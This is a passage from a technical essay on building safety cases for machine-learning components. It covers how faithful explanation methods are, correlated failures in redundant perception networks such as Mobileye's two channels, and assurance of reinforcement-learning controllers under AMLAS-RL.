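m = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) − 2 × max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.9).

At x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, the margin is 0.6. Three common kinds of explanation give different accounts of that result:

| Method | What it computes | Result |
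|---|---|---|
| Saliency map, using gradients | How fast the margin changes when one input changes slightly | 0 for x₁, −3 for x₂ |
| Feature attribution, using Shapley values | Each input's share of the margin | +0.9 for x₁, −0.3 for x₂ |
| Counterfactual | The smallest change that alters the answer | Raise x₂ from 0.4 to 0.6 |

x₁ would look irrelevant on the saliency map, because a slight increase in x₁ raises the margin through the first term and lowers it by the same amount through the second. The map is correct, but it only shows the effect of very small changes. If x₁ were 0, the margin would also be 0 and the network would not report a pedestrian.

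To calculate Shapley values, engineers start from a blank image, add the inputs in every possible order, and average the change each one causes. Adding x₁ raises the margin by 1.2 if it comes first and by 0.6 if it comes second, so its share is 0.9. The shares add up to the margin, but they depend on the choice of blank image. If that image is black, every black pixel has a share of zero, even if the network detected a pedestrian by her black coat.

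Saliency maps also can't show which property of a region mattered. A map might highlight a traffic light without showing whether the network responds to its colour. *OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses counterfactuals to address this. It represents a street scene as separate objects and searches for a few changes in their position or appearance that would alter the network's decision. In one example, a network judges that the car can move left, and moving the cars parked on the left closer reverses the decision.

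Concept-based methods summarise many explanations in terms that people can name, such as "wheels" or "wind noise". Other methods analyse a network's internal features. For example, a sparse autoencoder splits the activity of the hidden units into many features, only a few of which are active for any one input. In the small network, an analyst might notice that the second term switches on only when the total brightness exceeds 0.9.

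### Claims about the model and claims about people

Explanations might support several claims in a safety case, each of which needs a different check:

| Claim | Subject | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The network uses relevant features | Model | Change those features and see whether the output changes as it should |
| A known shortcut is absent | Model | Add and remove the misleading cue and see whether the output stays the same |
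| Engineers have diagnosed a failure | Model | Correct the supposed cause and see whether the failure disappears |
| An operator can detect a wrong output | Human user | Compare how many errors people catch, and how many correct outputs they reject, with and without explanations |

To support the claims about the model, an explanation has to be faithful. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that reflects what the model does, rather than what a person would do with the same input. A heatmap centred on a pedestrian may look right because a person would look there.

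To support the claim about operators, an explanation must be faithful, and operators must also understand it and act on it in time. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) points out that the usual faithfulness measures leave people out, and it tests whether people understand a model rather than whether they trust it.

Zemni and colleagues also ran a user study, reported in slides from Criteo AI Lab (2025). Of 20 people who saw counterfactuals, 65% identified a bias in the driving model, compared with none of the 20 who saw no explanations. The first group also predicted the model's decisions on new images correctly 70% of the time, against 52% for the second. This is encouraging evidence that counterfactuals help people examine a model, but it doesn't show that a driver or remote operator would notice a single wrong output in traffic.

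McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, distinguish the people who need explanations by why and when they need them. A regulator deciding whether to approve a system needs an account of the whole model before deployment. An operator needs an explanation of the current output, for example to understand why a car is handing over control. A doctor may have several minutes to read one, but a driver who has to take over immediately does not. McDermid and colleagues also warn that explanations that look more rigorous than they are lead to unjustified trust.

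Accident investigators need to explain a particular output and recommend ways to prevent similar accidents. Their hardest case may be a pedestrian the detector missed, because many explanation methods need a detection to explain. Investigators could instead edit the recorded image, for example by changing the colour of the pedestrian's coat, until the detector finds her. Several edits might work, so one successful edit would suggest a cause without proving that it was the only one.

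### Explanations in a medical safety argument

*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021), by Yan Jia and colleagues, is the most direct analysis of explanations as safety evidence. Their example is a system that helps clinicians decide when to take a patient off a mechanical ventilator. No specification defines exactly when a patient is ready, so developers cannot check the model against one. Explanations let clinicians compare what the model relies on with what they know about breathing and recovery.

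Jia and colleagues consider what explanations can contribute at each phase of development. During training, for instance, a feature attribution could reveal that the model relies on which ward a patient is in, perhaps because of how the hospital collected its data. During verification, a counterfactual could show that a tiny change in one measurement reverses the model's advice. Once the model is in use, an explanation beside each recommendation could give a clinician a reason to reject that recommendation.

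They also draw a GSN safety argument in which explanations are part of the evidence. They conclude that explanation methods are valuable but "not sufficient in themselves" to assure safety. An attribution might show that the model relies on sensible measurements, but developers still need test results to show how often the model recommends removing the ventilator too early.

McDermid and colleagues add that these explanations describe a model's behaviour without justifying it. A feature may have a large weight simply because it improved accuracy in training. To justify relying on that feature, developers have to explain their decisions about the data and the training process, which they are meant to record under AMLAS.

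### The horse classifier that relied on a source tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two image classifiers trained on a public set of 9,963 photographs. Both had excellent test accuracy in categories including horses. The researchers produced heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a classifier's output among the pixels of the image.

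The heatmap for a neural network highlighted the horse and its rider, while the heatmap for an older kind of classifier mostly highlighted the lower left corner of the picture, which contained a source tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed the pattern. Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the problem by editing images. Cutting out the tag made the older classifier much less confident that the picture showed a horse but hardly affected the neural network. Pasting a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

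Test accuracy did not reveal the shortcut because the test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that test sets often share misleading patterns with the training data. Similarly, *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (2026) reports that earlier studies found driving models with no perception could look competitive on recorded traffic.

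The neural network also used a shortcut. The researchers had padded the edges of pictures to make them square, and the network used the plain blue padding around many aeroplane pictures to recognise aeroplanes. They had inspected heatmaps for all 20 categories by hand without noticing this. They found it only after a program grouped similar heatmaps and showed that the network used several distinct strategies for aeroplanes. Changing the padding then strongly affected the network's answers.

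### The 2018 sanity checks

A heatmap can look convincing even if it hardly depends on the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, starting with the layer nearest the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a useful explanation should change. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

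Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse map from one of the network's later layers, passed both tests. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Their maps barely changed when the weights were randomized, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training. An engineer who used one of these maps to debug a pedestrian detector might see a clear outline of a pedestrian regardless of what the detector had learned.

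Adebayo and colleagues tested integrated gradients, another attribution method. After they randomised several of the network's layers, the outline of a bird was still visible in the explanation, but the pattern of positive and negative scores had changed completely. They therefore advise against judging explanations by eye.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that whether a method passes the sanity checks depends on the task. Guided Backprop, for example, passed when the images contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. A team should therefore run the checks on its own network and task rather than choose a method from a published list of passes and failures.

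### Newer tests of faithfulness

A common test of a saliency map's faithfulness removes the parts of an image that the map marks as important and measures how quickly the network's confidence falls. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) show in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* that the result depends on the removal method. They tested saliency methods on a network that classifies breast scans and calculated the area under the confidence curve, where a smaller area indicates a more faithful map.

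| Order of removal | Area with black patches | Area when the network ignores the patches |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |

With black patches, HiResCAM did no better than removing parts at random, and even Grad-CAM was barely better. Both clearly beat random removal when the researchers made the network ignore the patches. Black patches are unlike anything in ordinary scans, so they may disrupt the network's output wherever they are placed. The network was right in only 57% of cases, so the methods might rank differently on a more accurate network. The effect of the removal procedure still matters to reviewers, who might otherwise attribute a flaw in the test to the map.

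Florez-Zela (2026), in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, examined a YOLO detector on two sets of recordings from moving cars, PIE and JAAD. One method covered parts of each image at random 2,000 times to find which parts the detection depended on. The faithfulness score depended heavily on the strength of the detection, with correlations of 0.70 in PIE and 0.82 in JAAD. A weak detection starts with low confidence, so the area under its confidence curve is small whatever the quality of the explanation map. A naive comparison would therefore suggest that explanations are most faithful for the weakest detections.

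After matching detections of similar strength, Florez-Zela still found less faithful maps in PIE across the middle of the range, so evidence that an explanation method works on one set of roads may not apply to another. The study also had to leave out every pedestrian without an accurate detection, and these are the pedestrians a safety case most needs to account for. They numbered 1,614 of 6,000 in PIE and 1,253 of 6,000 in JAAD, although the detector's confidence threshold was only 0.001.

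Methods that analyse internal features face similar doubts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four leading autoencoder designs on artificial data with known features. Three of the designs recovered only 7 to 9% of those features, even though they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. On real networks, autoencoders with partly random features scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) likewise found similar interpretability scores for trained networks and networks with random weights, much as the 2018 checks did for some saliency maps.

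Even if a feature is real, engineers need to know its effect. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attributions for 116 internal features with the effects of changing those features. SHAP attributions, which approximate Shapley values, correlated with the size of the effect at about 0.26 to 0.28 but did not reliably predict its direction. In a braking system, the direction is whether a feature makes the car more or less likely to stop.

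Some newer driving models can answer questions about a scene in words, but their answers are not good evidence of how they drive. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) cites a benchmark in which the accuracy of such models' answers about causes was uncorrelated with the accuracy of the paths they predicted.

Editing the scene gives more direct evidence. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) removed a pedestrian from 246 real street scenes and compared the paths that six driving models planned with and without her. They also varied the car's speed in the input. In 787 cases, the path planned without the pedestrian came within 1 metre of her position. Including her led the model to plan a clearly safer path in only 15 of those cases (1.9%). The models' rankings on standard benchmarks did not reveal this.

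The experiment has limits. The original car was often standing still, so the camera images may not have matched the higher speeds, and no car drove the planned paths. Even so, a map that highlighted the pedestrian would have been misleading evidence for these models, because noticing her would rarely have led to a safer plan.

### Evidence for a claim, or a way to find defeaters?

Supporters of using explanations as evidence can point to the ventilator example. Where no specification exists, expert review of what a model relies on adds information that accuracy figures do not. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) accepts that a precise and correct explanation would help a certification authority understand a system properly, but notes that nobody can guarantee such an explanation and that concrete methods for showing one to be correct are still lacking.

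The more cautious view is that explanations should only help developers find defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or its evidence. The horse classifier supports this view, because once the heatmap had drawn attention to the source tag, Lapuschkin and colleagues could test their suspicion by editing pictures, and the result did not depend on the heatmap being faithful. When a heatmap shows no suspicious regions, there is no specific suspicion to test, and the network may still use a shortcut that people overlook, like the blue padding, or can't recognise. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) gives the example of networks that can determine a person's sex from a brain scan, although clinicians generally can't identify the features that reveal it.

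Explanations can be good at finding problems. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes an experiment with artificial misleading sounds in the training data. The models learned four of these sounds as shortcuts. A concept-based method identified three clearly and the fourth vaguely, with no false alarms. But even if all four count as successes, the method could still miss up to 53% of shortcuts, at 95% confidence. It is therefore useful for finding shortcuts, but its results are weak evidence that none remain.

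An explanation of a network's output can't by itself establish that the network uses the right features or has no shortcuts, because developers need edited images or new test data to confirm what the explanation suggests. If a heatmap suggests that a pedestrian detector relies on the stripes of a crossing, its developers can record the heatmap in the development log, test the detector on pedestrians away from crossings, and use those results in the safety case. Explanations may be an essential part of a system that relies on an operator to detect errors, but evidence that the operator can do so has to come from trials with operators.

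## Do two different networks make a stronger case than one?

A pedestrian detector may have a weakness that no test, proof or heatmap has revealed. A second detector with a different design might find the pedestrians that the first one misses. Suppose each misses the pedestrian in 1 encounter out of 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss her with probability

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

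or once in a million encounters.

If the two detectors fail independently, the case for the pair also needs far less test data. By the 3/n rule, about 3,000 encounters without a miss support a limit of 1 in 1,000 for each detector, and multiplying the two limits gives 1 in a million for the pair. Testing the pair directly for that limit takes 3 million encounters. However, developing the detectors separately does not guarantee that they fail independently.

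### Why separate development is not enough

Suppose 1% of encounters are hard, perhaps because the pedestrian is half hidden at dusk. Each network misses her in 10% of the hard encounters, independently of the other, and never fails in the easy ones. Each network still fails in 0.01 × 0.1 = 1 encounter in 1,000. But both fail in

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 encounter in 10,000,

which is a hundred times the rate that multiplication predicted. A miss by one network is a sign that the encounter is hard, so the other network is more likely to miss too.

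Eckhardt and Lee published the general formula in 1985, for programs written by separate teams. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly developed program, or a newly trained network, fails on input x. Two of them developed separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

In the example, the squared mean is 0.000001 and the variance is 0.000099, so the variation in difficulty accounts for 99% of the joint failures. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which is very unlikely for street scenes.

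Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that use different methods, so that an input can be hard for one team's program and easy for the other's:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance can be negative, which is better than independence. If a camera has trouble only in low sun and a radar only beside metal barriers, and the two conditions never coincide, the channels never fail together. But if a tenth of each channel's hard encounters are also hard for the other, with the same 10% miss rates, both fail in 1 encounter in 100,000, ten times the independent rate.

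### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch a missile interceptor. After passing 200 acceptance tests, the programs ran on a million random cases.

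Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right in 99% of cases. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, when their individual failure rates predicted only about 126 if they had failed independently. Some programmers had made the same mistake. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0° or 180°, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two angles. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first also failed in all 37 of those cases.

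Redundancy still helped a great deal. According to the published counts, an average program failed in 702 cases per million, while an average pair failed together in 13. The pair's rate was 54 times lower than a single program's, but 36 times higher than it would have been if the programs had failed independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work by Hatton, which also found that using several versions can bring useful gains even when their failures are not independent. Knight and Leveson did not reject the technique, and they warned that their result came from a single application.

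A summary score can hide the difference. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measures the gain from voting as a share of the gain expected if failures were independent. On a similar measure, the average pair of interceptor programs scores 98%, which sounds almost perfect. A safety case should therefore state the joint failure rate itself.

### Do neural networks share their errors?

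Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help…?*, measured the correlation ρ between the errors of different networks. If each network fails with a small probability p, then

P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p².

For two networks that each fail once in 1,000 cases, this gives:

| Correlation ρ | Both fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 |
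| 0.25 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 0.6 | 1 in 1,700 |

The measured correlations were near the bottom of the table. The correlation was 0.71 for pairs of small networks that classified handwritten letters and about 0.74 for pairs that classified tiny photographs. Changing the architecture or the random starting weights made almost no difference. Training the two networks on separate data reduced the correlation to about 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for photographs. In another experiment, five networks received views of three-dimensional digits from different angles, and the average correlation was about 0.25.

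Gottschalk and colleagues also trained two networks to avoid each other's mistakes. They got the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to 72%.

The networks' errors were correlated even within groups of images that were about equally difficult, judged by how uncertain the networks were. The correlation was 0.23 to 0.45 in the most uncertain group and about 1 in the most confident group, so when the networks were confidently wrong, they were nearly always wrong together. Incorrect labels may explain some of this correlation. These networks had error rates of 9% to 34%, and the same correlations may not hold for a detector that fails once in 1,000 encounters.

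Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, compared seven modern object detectors in the CARLA driving simulator, counting both missed objects and false detections as errors. Two versions of YOLO were both wrong about 14.5% of objects, while the best of the 21 pairs, FCOS and SSD, were both wrong about 7.1%. If the detectors' errors had been independent, their individual error rates would have given roughly 3.5% and 3.9%. Architecture therefore mattered more here than in the 2021 experiments, but even the best pair shared nearly twice as many errors as independence predicts.

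Buying the second network from another company may not help much. In a forecasting task, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between language models from three companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. If perception networks behave the same way, two networks will become less diverse as developers improve them.

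Different sensors give a better reason to expect diversity, because fog affects a radar much less than a camera. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compared camera and lidar (laser-based) detectors on 0.4 million labelled objects. Which sensor did better depended on the type of object rather than its distance, and lidar had no advantage for small objects near the car. The causes of failure also interacted, so engineers can't predict performance on a rainy night by adding the effect of rain to the effect of darkness.

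### Voting and disagreement

Identical copies of a network give identical answers unless the hardware fails, so comparing them detects only hardware faults. With different networks, engineers have to decide what the car does when the answers differ. The table applies the hard-input example to both kinds of error. Each network alone misses 10 in 10,000 pedestrians and raises 10 false alarms in 10,000 cases without a pedestrian.

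| Rule | Missed pedestrians per 10,000 | False alarms per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 10 | 10 |
| Brake if either of two detects her | 1 | 19 |
| Brake only if both detect her | 19 | 1 |
| Brake if at least two of three detect her | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Brake if both detect her, slow down if they disagree | 1, plus 18 where the car only slows | 1, plus 18 slowdowns |

The majority vote reduces both kinds of error, but needs a third network. Its advantage can also be small. In Nagao and Machida's tests, the best single detector had a mean average precision of 0.588. Combining four detectors, and keeping objects that at least two of them found, raised this to 0.609, but adding a fifth reduced it to 0.559. The share of objects that at least one detector got right kept rising, from 81% with one detector to 96% with five, but the share that all of them got right fell to 63%.

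Majority voting also requires answers that can match. Mobileye, a maker of driving systems, points out that one planner might suggest turning left, another turning right and a third going straight. In its own design, one system instead plans, a second checks the plan, and a third provides a fallback.

Disagreement detection works best where stopping is safe. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red if its two programs disagreed. On the Airbus A310, a disagreement disconnected the flap control system, and the crew had backup procedures for landing without it. A car in the fast lane of a motorway has no equally simple option. Comparing two networks also can't detect an error when both miss the same pedestrian, because they agree.

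### Mobileye's two channels

Mobileye has built its safety argument around two separate sensing channels, one using only cameras and the other using radar and lidar. Each channel builds its own complete model of the surroundings, whereas many competitors fuse all the sensor data into one model. In *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020), the company says it runs a separate development fleet for each channel. Its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, compares the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely both are to crash at once.

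Weast (2020) multiplies the two channels' failure rates in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles*, written for Mobileye's then owner, Intel. If each channel has a dangerous failure once in 10,000 hours, Weast concludes, both fail together once in 100 million hours. Mobileye accordingly states on its *True Redundancy* page that tens of thousands of hours of validation data are enough for a channel, while a fused system would need hundreds of millions.

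The company's more careful version does not assume perfect independence. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) considers three subsystems that vote, and assumes that any two fail together at most c times as often as independence predicts. If each subsystem misses a danger with probability at most p, and invents one with probability at most p, the probability of either error after the vote is at most

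6cp².

The target is 10⁻⁹ per hour, and the paper concludes that about 10⁵ test examples for each subsystem could replace 10⁹ for the whole system. But with p = 10⁻⁵, the formula meets the target only if c is below 1.7. In the hard-input example c is 100, and for the average pair of Knight and Leveson's programs it is about 36.

The paper does not measure c. It argues from physics that radar works in bad weather but has trouble with metal objects, while cameras have the opposite strengths. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but it tends to make a camera miss objects and a lidar detect objects that aren't there. These are good reasons to expect fewer shared failures, but they don't show that c is below 1.7. They also leave out causes of shared failure unrelated to the weather. A parked van hides a child from every sensor on the car, and if no training data show people lying in the road, the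 networks in both channels may both miss a person lying there.

Another problem with Weast's multiplication is that the result depends on the unit of time. Two independent channels that each fail once in 10,000 hours will both fail within the same hour once in 100 million hours, but within the same minute only once in 6 billion hours. The right figure depends on how long a failure lasts. If mud covers the camera for the rest of a journey, the other channel has to work alone throughout. Shashua counts the ability to keep driving after one channel fails as an advantage of the design. But if every failure causes a crash, a car relying on one such channel would crash once in 10,000 hours, five times as often as human drivers have injury crashes by Weast's figure (once in 50,000 hours).

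Mobileye has since put less weight on failure rates alone. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) call a long average time between failures critical but not sufficient. They also require the developer to eliminate unreasonable risks.

### What a case has to show

Without any evidence of diversity, a car that brakes when either channel detects a pedestrian still misses her no more often than its better channel does. That is all a safety case can claim at first. To claim more, developers can use the identity

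P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A fails).

They therefore have to run both channels on the same encounters and measure how often B fails when A fails. Suppose A fails once in 1,000 encounters, and B detects the pedestrian in all of 300 independent encounters where A missed her. B's failure rate in such encounters is then below 1%, at 95% confidence, and the joint rate is below about 1 in 100,000. But collecting 300 natural failures of A takes about 300,000 encounters, as many as a direct test of the pair would need.

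Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing a low enough correlation between the two networks' failures takes about as much data as testing the complete system. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, made a similar argument about conventional programs. When failure rates must be extremely low, they argued, experiments cannot justify assuming independence, and subjective arguments are too weak to make it an axiom.

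Developers can collect failures of A faster by staging them, for example by driving into low sun on a test track. This gives good evidence about causes they already know. For unknown causes, the case needs an analysis of what the channels share, including training recordings, labelling instructions, maps, clocks and power supplies. It also needs separate failure rates for conditions that disable one channel, because in thick fog the car may be relying on the radar alone and so fail as often as the radar does.

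Having a second channel doesn't justify poor engineering in the first. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses the example of BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which switches to a safe fallback path when at least two safety checks, each based on a different sensor channel, detect a violation. Even so, the paper requires developers to build each channel to the original level of integrity.

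Finally, the case has to include false alarms and lost availability under the same rule it uses to claim fewer misses. Weast treats false positives mainly as a comfort issue if other drivers keep a safe distance, but also notes that drivers often follow too closely. The 2017 Mobileye paper acknowledges that needless hard braking at high speed can be dangerous. In the table, braking when either network detects a pedestrian nearly doubles the false alarms. Slowing down after a disagreement is gentler, but a car that assesses 500 empty crossings a day would do it needlessly almost once a day.

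## How is a controller trained by reinforcement learning argued to be safe?

The safety case for a controller trained by reinforcement learning has to cover sequences of actions. Turning left may be safe for a robot at one moment and a mistake at another, depending on where the turn leads several seconds later. The controller therefore has no fixed set of correct answers, unlike a pedestrian detector, which a tester can check one image at a time against the correct answer for each.

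The controller also generates its own training data, because its actions determine which situations it meets. A robot that soon learns to keep away from obstacles gets little further practice near them. Exploration, or trying actions whose results are unknown, provides that missing practice. It also leads to mistakes, so developers usually have the controller explore in a simulator.

The reward is only a proxy for what the developers want, and a formula with a large penalty for collisions can still make crashing score better than waiting. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, trained a small rover in simulation to drive along a corridor. At each step it received the distance it had advanced, minus 1. Reaching the end earned it 300 points and a collision lost it 100. The 1-point deduction was meant to stop the rover from avoiding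 collisions by standing still. But if the rewards are added up without weighting, standing still for a full episode of 1,000 steps scores −1,000, while crashing in the first step scores about −101. Training algorithms usually give later rewards less weight, which narrows the gap. The rover learned to drive well anyway, and Nesti and colleagues did not try to optimise the reward formula.

### How AMLAS-RL changes AMLAS

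*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* adapts the York method to such controllers and calls the result AMLAS-RL. It keeps the six stages:

| Stage | Change for reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | None |
| 2. Requirements | The component's requirements overlap with those of the whole system |
| 3. Data | A training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan replace the three data sets |
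| 4. Learning | The development log includes the reward function |
| 5. Verification | Testers look for unsafe behaviour that a high reward could hide |
| 6. Deployment | The log of erroneous behaviour covers sequences of states |

The overlap in Stage 2 arises because the controller decides what the vehicle does. Developers can apply a requirement such as "do not hit the obstacle" almost directly to a controller that both steers and sets the speed, whereas for a detector they have to translate "stop for pedestrians" into a detection rate. The overlap is smaller if the controller only steers.

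The four data properties from AMLAS still apply in Stage 3, but mostly to the simulator. Its physics must be accurate, its sensor readings must be relevant to the real sensors, and it must cover the operating environment completely. The fourth property, balance, depends on the training plan, which must make the controller revisit situations often enough. An independent team writes the verification plan and does not show it to the developers.

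AMLAS-RL does not resolve an overlap between Stages 3 and 4. Stage 3 specifies what the controller should experience in training, but the reward, which developers design in Stage 4, influences where the controller goes. If they raise the penalty for collisions, the controller may spend less time near obstacles under the same training plan. Developers therefore can't finish the argument about the data until they have chosen the reward. The York team plans to study this overlap with a physical robot.

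### A simulated delivery vehicle

The paper's example is a two-wheeled vehicle that carries goods to a destination past one obstacle and eight unsafe zones, where the goods might suffer damage. Everything starts in a random position. The vehicle has three safety requirements:

- **SR1:** It reaches the destination before its energy runs out, after 250 time steps, with a probability of at least 0.6.
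- **SR2:** It spends no longer than 20 steps in an unsafe zone.
- **SR3:** It "will not collide with the obstacle on any mission with probability of 0.1".

A vehicle that avoids a collision in only one mission out of ten would satisfy SR3 as written. The intended limit is almost certainly a collision probability of at most 0.1, since the team checks a formula with that limit. But the printed formulas swap the labels for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The printed reward also mistakenly subtracts a negative cost, which would give the vehicle points for collisions. The reported results make sense only if the team used the intended versions, but a reviewer of a real safety case would first have to get the requirement, the formulas and the reward corrected.

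As intended, the reward gives points for approaching the goal and deducts 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. One collision carries the same penalty as 100 steps in unsafe zones, a trade-off that appears in none of the requirements. The penalty for the 21st step in a zone is also no larger than for the first, although SR2 sets a limit of 20 steps. A high total reward is therefore poor evidence that the vehicle meets its requirements.

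The verification team ran 500 missions with random positions and 250 that started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. The team also used 5,000 missions to build a simplified probabilistic model, and a model-checking program calculated the results for that model.

| | Limit | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal in time | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
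| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The paper concludes that the vehicle generally complies but fails SR1 and SR2 when it starts near the obstacle, and it recommends returning to Stage 3. The targeted tests were worthwhile because they revealed a problem with unsafe zones that the random tests had missed.

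The evidence on SR1 is weaker than the paper suggests. With 500 missions, the estimate is 60.8% and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 56% to 65%, so the test does not show that the true probability is at least 60%. With 250 missions, the estimate is 57.6% and the interval is about 51% to 64%, so that test does not show that the true probability is below 60% either.

SR2 sets a limit of 20 steps for every mission, but the team compared that limit with an average. The average could be 15.51 steps even if almost three-quarters of the missions broke the limit, at 21 steps each. The team should have reported the share of missions over the limit. The average of 23.48 near the obstacle does show a violation, because an average can exceed 20 only if some missions do.

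Few other safety cases exist for comparison. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate framework and demonstrates it on three small-drone applications. An earlier safety case covered a component on a physical model car, the Quanser QCar, but it applied only three AMLAS stages, and only after the component had been built.

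### Why a limit on the average cost is not enough

Developers can separate safety from the reward by giving each unsafe event a cost. Constrained training then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward for which

E[C] ≤ d,

where C is the total cost of an episode and d is the budget. Many algorithms do this by subtracting λ(E[C] − d) from the expected reward and raising λ whenever the average cost is over budget.

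*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) shows that a policy can meet a budget for average cost even if some episodes far exceed it. If 90 episodes out of 100 have zero cost and the other 10 have a cost of 100 each, the average is 10. The policy meets a budget of 25, although one episode in ten has four times that cost. A budget of 25 does ensure that at most a quarter of episodes have a cost of 100 or more, but it doesn't limit the cost of the worst episode.

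Tetteh and Fleming also measured the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes, in the same simulator that AMLAS-RL uses. On one navigation task with a cost limit of 25, an algorithm called CPO had an average cost of 19, but its worst 10% of episodes averaged 139. It also hardly did the task, earning a reward of 2.9. Three other algorithms earned rewards of about 25, but their average costs were 47 to 52. When they tightened the constraints, the reward fell towards zero and the worst 10% of episodes still had an average cost above about 130.

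The result depends on the task. In simulated locomotion, where the cost counted steps above a speed limit, several methods brought the worst tenth of episodes within budget without losing most of the reward. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the methods work when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and successful. In the crowded navigation tasks, safe episodes were either rare or unproductive.

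*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) constrains the worst episodes directly during training. This is stricter than limiting the average over all episodes, but it still limits only the average over the worst ones. If the ten worst episodes out of 100 may average 25, one can reach 250 as long as the other nine are at zero. The paper therefore adds a reachability analysis after training, which estimates the states the robot could enter.

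### The AI Clinician

Penalties have similar limits in medicine. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis. The AI Clinician learned from hospital records, without trying out treatments on patients. Its original reward depended only on whether the patient survived for 90 days.

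The team worked with clinical experts to define four hazardous decisions, such as giving a patient with low blood pressure no drugs and little or no fluid. They then retrained the model with a 30-point penalty for each hazardous decision, having found that number by trial and error.

| Who chose the dose | Hazardous decisions out of 984,269 |
|---|---|
| Human clinicians | 21,489 |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 |
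| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 |

The retrained model made 12% fewer hazardous decisions than the clinicians, but only 6% fewer than the original model. A penalty discourages hazardous decisions but does not rule them out. The comparison with clinicians needs care, because some of them probably had good reasons for their decisions that the records don't show. A patient with a brain haemorrhage, for instance, may need unusually high blood pressure. Festor and colleagues did not assess what happened to patients after these decisions, and they left out the data and deployment stages of AMLAS.

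### Overriding the learned controller

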